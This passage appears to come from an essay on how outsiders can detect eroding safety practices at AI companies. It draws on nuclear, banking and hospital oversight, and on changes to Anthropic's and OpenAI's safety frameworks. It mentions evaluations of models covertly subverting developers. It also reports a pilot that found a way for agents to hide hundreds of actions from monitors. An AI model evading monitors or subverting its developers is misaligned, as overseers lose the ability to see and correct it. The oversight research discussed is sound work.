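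A short visit to an AI company would have the same problem. Staff who know they should read every alert will probably read more of them during the three weeks an outsider sits nearby. But the effect should be weaker for a norm that has eroded completely. Hospital staff know they should clean their hands, whereas AI company staff who think the rule is to read a weekly sample of alerts will keep doing so in front of the observer. A visitor may therefore miss the shortcuts that staff are slightly ashamed of but still see the ones they consider normal.

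Assessors can get around much of this by asking for records from before they arrived. The hospital's electronic system had data on the week before each audit, and AI companies have the equivalent in their logs. Longer stays may help too, because unusual behaviour is hard to keep up for months.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and most sites now have at least two. Federal rules require each plant to give inspectors an office and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings, watch maintenance and read the plant's own log of problems. Plants pay for inspection through fees to the NRC, but they can't choose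 their inspectors or send them away. An inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years, so that familiarity doesn't weaken their judgement.

The NRC also has a rule for detecting when many small problems share a cultural cause. Inspectors rate how serious each finding is, then match its main contributor to a list of about 20 causes, such as going ahead despite being unsure or failing to evaluate a known problem properly. If enough findings in 12 months have the same cause, the NRC declares a cross-cutting theme and raises it in the plant's assessment letter. A wrongly set valve, a late test and a missing signature might each be trivial, but together with a few more findings they can reveal that crews at the plant habitually go ahead when unsure.

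The threshold was four findings for years, and the NRC later raised it to six. A low threshold gives more false alarms. If 12 findings fell at random on 20 equally common causes, the chance that at least four would share a cause is about 4%. With 24 findings, that chance would be about 50%, and a threshold of six would cut it to about 2%. But a higher threshold also delays the warning when the problem is real.

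An AI company could apply the same rule to its incidents and exceptions, as long as it accounted for changes in how thoroughly it searched its logs.

Permanent inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had inspectors at the site while this happened. In 2004, the investigative arm of Congress concluded that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given it an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant. Two years later, the NRC revised its list of causes to cover safety culture more fully. The counting rule works only if somebody first recognises each item as a finding, and an inspector who has seen boric acid on the same pipes for years may not recognise it as one.

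### Sitting in on the board

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank decided that looking at capital and paperwork had not been enough. In 2011, it set up a team of organisational psychologists and ordinary supervisors to supervise behaviour and culture. The team reads board minutes, surveys staff and interviews directors individually. It also sits in on a board meeting and notes who speaks, whether anyone challenges the chief executive, and what happens when somebody does.

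The team then compares these sources. If every director says in private that dissent is welcome, but nobody dissents in the meeting or in two years of minutes, the team asks the board to explain the discrepancy. The bank has to respond, and the supervisors can return later to see what has changed.

The central bank has mostly published descriptions of cases, so it is hard to tell whether reviewed banks go on to fail less often than others. Directors may also act differently because they know a psychologist is watching. But a board that has deferred to its chief executive for ten years may find it hard to argue convincingly for an afternoon, and the observer's presence can't change the minutes of past meetings. An AI company could use the same method on its release meetings, with an outsider noting which side has to prove its case and whether objections get an answer.

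The culture among supervisors can also go wrong. In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not acted before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed people at the New York Fed and found that supervisors deferred to the firms they watched, feared contradicting their superiors, and sought a consensus that watered down their findings. Examiners stationed at a bank depended on it for information and wanted to keep relations friendly. Supervisors can come to take the side of the firm they supervise, which is known as capture, and one interviewee had seen this happen within three weeks.

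People gave these interviews after a disaster, so hindsight may have sharpened their criticism. A later dispute suggests that the problem outlasted the report, which had recommended hiring outspoken examiners. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later, and she said it was for refusing to soften a finding about the firm's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded her colleagues, and on one recording an examiner worries that hard questions might discourage the firm from disclosing things in future.

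### METR at Anthropic

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has the same worry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face breach, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

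Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

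METR may publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than evaluators seemed likely to get. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

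Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

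### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Its earlier work with outsiders had centred on testing models. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that those teams had tested GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking and deception. Under the new agreements, assessors can also see some of the source code, training data and monitoring systems that OpenAI's researchers use.

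Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
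- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely to avoid looking bad. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its findings.

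Conversations with staff have stricter rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

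The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. A signed statement would also make a better baseline than an anonymous quotation. However, erosion often appears first in casual remarks. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team now reads only a sample of its alerts. If the logs are inconclusive and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers will learn that something is missing but not what. The engineer also has to be on the approved list or accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation. That is a lot to ask so soon after the company dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

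In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and he is right on the published terms.

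### Which arrangements could find an eroded norm

Testing a model can reveal that it is dangerous, but not whether the company's staff are careful or have stopped reading alerts. To detect erosion, assessors need to see how people work and compare it with a baseline. The table gives the terms of each arrangement and what it could contribute.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms | Chance of finding erosion |
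|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people since October; broad access; no veto on publication | Good, if METR looks at practices over time |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish | Poor |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; approved staff; attestation | Fair for the handling of flagged behaviour |
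| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a planned test of monitors | Sets its own priorities within that run | Fair for monitoring, if METR repeats the test |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Part of the first phase, with public reporting to follow | Fair, if it sees older versions of the tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings | Poor |

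ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the scope of Transluce's work. If OpenAI has dropped some tests over the past two years, Transluce could find that they are missing, but it would have to compare the current tests with the old ones to learn that they used to exist.

Apollo's third claim may be the most useful for detecting erosion. Its researchers will check whether models have attempted subversion during internal use by examining behaviour that monitors flagged and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. They could find flags that nobody answered, or responses to flags that became shorter during the year. But the agreed period may be too short to show the change.

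METR is much better placed at Anthropic, because it is allowed to publish on the company's practices and its staff can hear things informally. It could attend the same meetings every month, or ask new and long-serving employees to describe the same safety step. It is not obliged to do these things, and its published work so far has mostly been about models and companies' arguments about them.

AI assessors also differ from nuclear and bank inspectors in who pays them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because, according to its own announcement, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three assessors. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion,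 but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks the refusal speaks well of Goodfire's motives, but he also finds that its role resembles contract work. An assessor that its client might want to buy has some reason to stay on good terms with that client.

### What outside assessors have published

METR's first attempt to cover several companies at once preceded these agreements. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report states that, apart from exceptions it marks, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether missing information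 affected the conclusions.

The report covered four companies over a fixed period, so METR could repeat it and compare the answers. If a company gave less access the second time, or took longer to provide the same records, that would itself be worth investigating.

Some shorter exercises have tested the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour. METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found new weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the weaknesses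 affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The OpenAI exercise had much more restrictive terms than METR's later work at Anthropic. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' work computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions independently, so readers of the summary can't be sure what is missing.

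The evaluators also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it while they were there. This was sensible for the same reason that the hospital study needed data from before the auditors arrived. If METR carries out the second monitor assessment that it and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on, it can check whether the old weaknesses have come back.

Since the embedding began, METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. They cover misalignment in high-stakes settings and the risks of automating research. Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin, so its findings on OpenAI are unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

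### What laws and audit proposals require

Nearly all of these arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). "Safety practices" is broad enough to include culture. But there are no uniform rules for such assessments, so one company could meet the promise by having six people read its incident records, and another by having a consultant read its policies.

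From January 2028, Illinois law SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit compares what a company does with what it has promised to do, so it should catch a team that skips promised tests but will probably miss the loss of an unwritten norm. Auditors could also catch weakened promises by listing changes to them since the previous audit.

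Miles Brundage launched AVERI, an AI auditing institute, in January 2026. He and 47 co-authors wrote its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The higher levels are better for detecting erosion, because a single audit provides at most a baseline for later comparison.

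Europe's Code of Practice requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes. It separately lists signs of a healthy risk culture. A company could ask the same evaluators to check for those signs, for example by interviewing people who had used its reporting channels. The Dutch method would also suit these evaluators, since it needs only old minutes, private interviews and attendance at one meeting.

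### Small teams and familiar faces

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement with the resident inspectors at large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with employee-level access also have as much to read as employees do, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He thinks they will fail to review something that no press release mentions.

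Krell is right about rare events. If a problem affects one job in a thousand, an evaluator who checks 60 random jobs has about a 6% chance of seeing it, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Erosion is different because it affects ordinary work. If people skip a safety step in 5% of jobs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such job, however large the company is. A small team can therefore detect a fairly common departure from a safety norm if it chooses the jobs itself and knows what the step used to be. Evaluators who may look only at agreed models and periods can't draw such a sample from the whole company.

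Concerns about capture are harder to address with numbers. The companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement, whereas a nuclear plant can't dismiss its inspectors. METR takes no fee, but it couldn't do much of its research without access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict with the companies. It has still criticized a company publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and wrote that the report did not "adequately support" this conclusion. METR published both the original and updated versions of its review and explained what had changed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

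One published disagreement can't rule out capture, because nobody outside knows which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. But a company and its evaluator could each keep a dated list of their disagreements and how they settled them. If they recorded fewer disagreements each year while the company grew, either the company had improved or the evaluator had become used to its practices. A second evaluator could then review the same records without seeing the first one's conclusions.

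Evaluators can get used to a site's problems even when they have no conflict of interest. One who sees the same unanswered alerts every week may stop mentioning them, just as a new employee would. Rotating evaluators helps, and seven years at one site would be far too long in an industry that changes so quickly. But departing evaluators take with them the memory of how the work used to be done, which is what newcomers most need to notice a change. Outgoing evaluators should therefore write down, step by step, what staff did on an ordinary day, and overlap with their successors for a few weeks.

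Evaluators could also rotate between companies. Apollo Research argues that outside assessors can spread their expertise over several developers, but only if outside assessments become normal rather than a one-off arrangement with one cooperative company. Someone who had spent six months at Anthropic would quickly notice if OpenAI skipped a step Anthropic considered obvious, or the reverse. Companies have reason to dislike rotation, since they fear evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. METR's security is also imperfect. In 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Rotating evaluators could leave technical details behind and take only questions about practice, such as how many alerts a person reads in a day and who can delay a release.

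## Tracking changes in published safety rules

Few people see an AI company's logs or attend its meetings, but anyone can read its published safety rules. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with a safety framework, including Anthropic, which published the first one in 2023. When a company revises its framework, outsiders can compare the versions without the company's permission and see which promises have changed.

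### How to code a revision

Social scientists turn texts into data by coding them, which means sorting passages into fixed categories. Coding a safety framework takes five steps.

1. Save a dated copy of every version, since companies can edit a web page without telling anyone.
2. Split each version into single commitments. "We will test models every three months and publish the results" contains two.
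3. Match each commitment with the old one and mark the change as stricter, looser, clearer or vaguer. List additions and deletions too.
4. Record the company's reason, how much notice it gave, and what had just happened, such as an accident, a competitor's launch or a missed deadline.
5. Have a second person code the same versions without seeing the first person's marks.

A change makes a rule stricter if the company could now break it by doing something the old version allowed, and looser if the company can now do something the old version prohibited. It makes the rule clearer if two readers would agree more often on whether the company had complied, and vaguer if they would agree less often. Some changes affect both strictness and clarity. For example, a company that replaces "test models frequently" with "test models once a year" has probably made its rule looser and clearer.

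Coders agree on some marks by luck, so researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. Suppose two people give 40 changes one main mark each and agree on 30, or 75%. If both mark half the changes looser, a fifth stricter, a fifth clearer and a tenth vaguer, they would agree on 34% by chance:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.62

The two readers' level of agreement is respectable, but they still disagree about ten changes. They should publish those ten separately, because if two careful readers interpret a rule differently, a company under pressure could also interpret it either way.

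### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The table codes seven of the changes, based on the new text and on Williams and Freund's comparison with the earlier one.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Looser, clearer |
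| Theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry | Looser |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold: can do an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold: can squeeze two years of AI progress into one | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered; no reason given | Looser |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, including some internal models | Stricter |
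| Sabotage by AI models | Not a separate category | A separate category, with reporting duties | Stricter |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No promise to match them | "Significant effort" to match them at similar cost | Stricter, but vague |

The change to the pledge to pause mattered far more than the other six, so a count of four looser changes and three stricter ones makes them look more balanced than they were. Coders should always publish the list of changes along with the count.

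Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it listed the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match.

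Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests were ambiguous. Models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out. The second reason was that governments had shown little interest in safety rules, and the third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

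According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. But they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Their argument is a good defence of admitting that the pledge was unrealistic, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for having let people believe that the pledge was binding, as Williams and Freund point out.

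Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. Critics could therefore object only after the old pledge was gone.

### Comparing with the first version

The pledge to pause was never absolute. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause. Williams and Freund also trace an escape clause through the versions:

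| Version | When competitors could affect Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | When another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | By default: Anthropic promises the strongest safeguards only if competitors have them too or it has a clear lead |

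Someone who compared only the last two versions might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made an existing condition more prominent. A comparison with the 2023 version shows that an exception for emergencies had become the normal case.

The middle step was easy to miss because Anthropic's October 2024 changelog, which lists what it calls the most notable changes under 11 headings, omits the wider escape clause. The changelog for version 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link to an explanation. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, perhaps because a mark-up of so many changes would be unreadable. Coders should therefore compare the full texts themselves.

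Anthropic then made two smaller changes to the threshold for automating AI research within five months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April, the company specified that AI capabilities as a whole had to advance twice as fast, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes made the rule clearer but also ruled out the reading that would have triggered it sooner, so one coder could reasonably mark them as clearer and another as looser.

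Other changes strengthened some checks on Anthropic's risk reports and weakened others. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them. It made this change because it was growing and wanted to restrict very sensitive information. The change reduced the number of readers whom Anthropic had described in February as a check on whether the public version left out anything important.

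### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the old version, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, and could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The new version has no low or medium ratings because, OpenAI said, these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

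Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, interpret the removal of the low and medium levels as encouraging OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI could already release such models, and had done so with o1, which it rated medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. Outsiders could once see a model move from low to medium, but now they learn of a danger only when it reaches high. "Vaguer" is therefore a better code for the change than "looser".

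Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's rules by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. Only a demand makes the action mandatory. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT, and found that it demands no evaluation or research in any of them. It requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18.

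The finding about demands would probably apply to any voluntary framework, since a company can ignore its own document. The low coverage is also unsurprising, because the framework is meant for severe harms and the list includes items like unequal performance across social groups. The paper is more useful on who can overrule whom. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, can "approve or reject" its recommendations or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions.

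The paper describes one version, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the chief executive's power has grown. Someone could apply the same method to the 2023 text and every later one. This would reveal if a rule that once requested a test now only allowed it, even if the sentence sounded much the same.

Coggins and colleagues also found that the framework gives the chief executive more freedom to release dangerous capabilities if other developers do so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules thus both now depend on what their competitors do.

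Later changes at OpenAI show why coders should track more than one document. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for training runs that are stricter in one respect, because several executives could each veto a run. The guidelines are separate from the Preparedness Framework, so anyone tracking only the framework would miss them. A company could also loosen a rule by moving it into a document that nobody tracks.

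### Learning or normalisation?

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for whether a company that revises its rules is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, its revisions would follow new safety evidence and would qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. If it is normalising deviance, its revisions would follow competitive events, make procedures more permissive, and further entrench the clauses about competitors. They say the test only partly separates the two, and they have not yet run it.

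Anthropic's escape clause fits the prediction about competitors well. The rest of the test is harder to apply because the same change can count as both learning and normalisation. Anthropic's July change to the AI research threshold was a qualification, which counts as learning, but also made the rule harder to trigger, which counts as normalisation.

The timing of a revision is also weak evidence of its cause, because so much happens in AI every month. Suppose competitors launch two notable models a month on average and researchers publish one important safety finding, all at random times. The 30 days before any given date would include a launch 86% of the time, a finding 63% of the time, and both 55% of the time. More than half of all revisions would therefore follow both kinds of event even if neither influenced them. Looking back only seven days cuts this to 8%, but would often miss the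 real cause, because a company can't rewrite a long policy in a week.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had this problem. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported safety evidence: it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. But it also told Business Insider that dropping the pause reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

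Coders should judge each change in a revision separately, by asking whether the evidence supports it, because the same revision can contain both learning and a concession to competitors. Ambiguous test results give a company reason to change how it decides that a model is dangerous, but little reason to give up a promise about what it will do once it has decided. Anthropic's argument for giving up such a promise rests mostly on competition.

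They should also record a kind of event that Barkett and colleagues leave out, which is the company's own rule becoming inconvenient. Three of Anthropic's revisions came at such a time:

- In October 2024, after finishing some evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so an exception became a rule change. It said that the short interval had led to rushed work.
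- In May 2025, it exempted more kinds of malicious insider from the security standard that it first put into effect that month. It argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect.
- In February 2026, it replaced the AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. The old threshold would have required a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

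Each reason is plausible, and people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to follow it. But this is also when a company has the most to gain from loosening the rule. Coders could record how soon after each change the old rule would have required something expensive, and look for companies that repeatedly find flaws just before then.

Another possibility fits neither of Barkett and colleagues' explanations. Anthropic's leaders knew they were giving up a pledge and explained why, so this wasn't normalised deviance. The result might be just as dangerous, but an internal monitor can't fix a decision that the leaders made openly. The remedy would have to come from regulation or an agreement between companies.

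### How little a few revisions prove

Suppose coders find ten changes in a framework, and eight of them loosen a rule. If every change were equally likely to loosen or tighten, the chance of at least eight loosening would be:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

This result just misses the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The evidence is even weaker than it suggests, because the calculation treats the ten changes as independent when the same people may have made all of them in one rewrite.

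It is safer to mark each revision as looser or stricter overall than to mark each change separately. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, which makes eight revisions. If looser and stricter revisions were equally likely, six or more of the eight would be looser 14% of the time, so it would take at least seven to bring the probability below 5%. If Anthropic instead had a 70% chance of loosening its policy at each revision, coders would have only about a 26% chance of seeing seven or more looser revisions.

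Companies copy each other's safety rules, so adding more companies to the comparison provides less independent evidence than one would expect. OpenAI, for example, cited documents from Anthropic and Meta to justify parts of its 2025 framework. If one company drops a pledge and four others follow, the four may have copied the first rather than decided independently.

The assumption of equal odds is also doubtful. A first version written in a hurry may contain pointless detail, and removing it would count as loosening. Rules ought to become stricter as models become more dangerous, so an unchanged framework could now be too weak. These counts can help readers choose which clauses to read closely, but tracing a few clauses, such as the escape clause, back to the first version gives better evidence than a percentage.

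### Following claims from one report to the next

Safety reports on models are easier to compare when a company states its conclusions in the same form each time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

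Readers can put these phrases in a table and add a column for each new report. A change from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" could be an honest account of a more capable model. It would be more worrying if the phrase stayed the same while the supporting tests disappeared, or if the risk rose from report to report and the company always concluded that it could go ahead. The August report also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous one, which saves readers some of the work.

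Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and keeps an archive of the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. One goal from February 2026 was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company has promised to try not to make a goal easier merely because it can't reach it. Outsiders can use the archive to check this by counting how many goals Anthropic met and how many it rewrote, though they mostly have to take its word that a goal was met.

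### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collects public documents and sends companies a 34-question survey. Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, and only three are about models used internally. Seven outside experts grade each area, and the institute averages their grades. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C.

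The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost". The finding is valuable because it covers four companies at once, but the grades are a poor way to detect such changes. Anthropic got a C+ both before and after it dropped its pledge. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, so OpenAI's practices may not have worsened.

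Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and their answers are self-reported. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the survey and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the score partly measures cooperation with the institute. The experts choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell why a grade changed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

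An index published twice a year can't replace a log of individual edits. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has tracked changes to AI companies' policies, including some the companies didn't announce. Such a log would be more useful if two people each classified every edit by the same rules, so that readers could compare companies and years.

### When the text and the practice diverge

If a framework requires "thorough testing" and the time spent on testing falls from 20 days to 9, coders comparing versions of the text will record no revision and might conclude that the company has not relaxed its standards.

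Loosening a rule does not always reduce safety. Before Anthropic deleted its pledge to pause, Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would ever do so. If they were right, the deletion changed the company's behaviour very little and made its policy more truthful. Condemning companies more harshly for deleting a promise than for silently neglecting it would encourage them to neglect promises rather than delete them. But even a promise that a company is unlikely to keep can have some effect, because employees can cite it in an argument and breaking it would be embarrassing.

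Outsiders can partly check whether a company follows its safety rules by comparing them with what it publishes about its practice. Anthropic has promised to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy deviations. If it reports several deviations without changing the rule, readers can ask when it will follow the rule again. If it reports none for years, they need an evaluator with access to its records to check whether there were any.

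## When monitoring works and when it fails

Companies have often had good evidence that a safety norm was eroding and carried on until there was an accident. Whether monitoring helps depends partly on factors other than the method, such as who receives the results and who pays the person collecting them.

### Someone has to be able to act

Transocean, the owner of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, surveyed the crew's views on safety weeks before the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. It had hired Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects ships and rigs, after serious accidents and near misses across the company. Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and talked to at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman.

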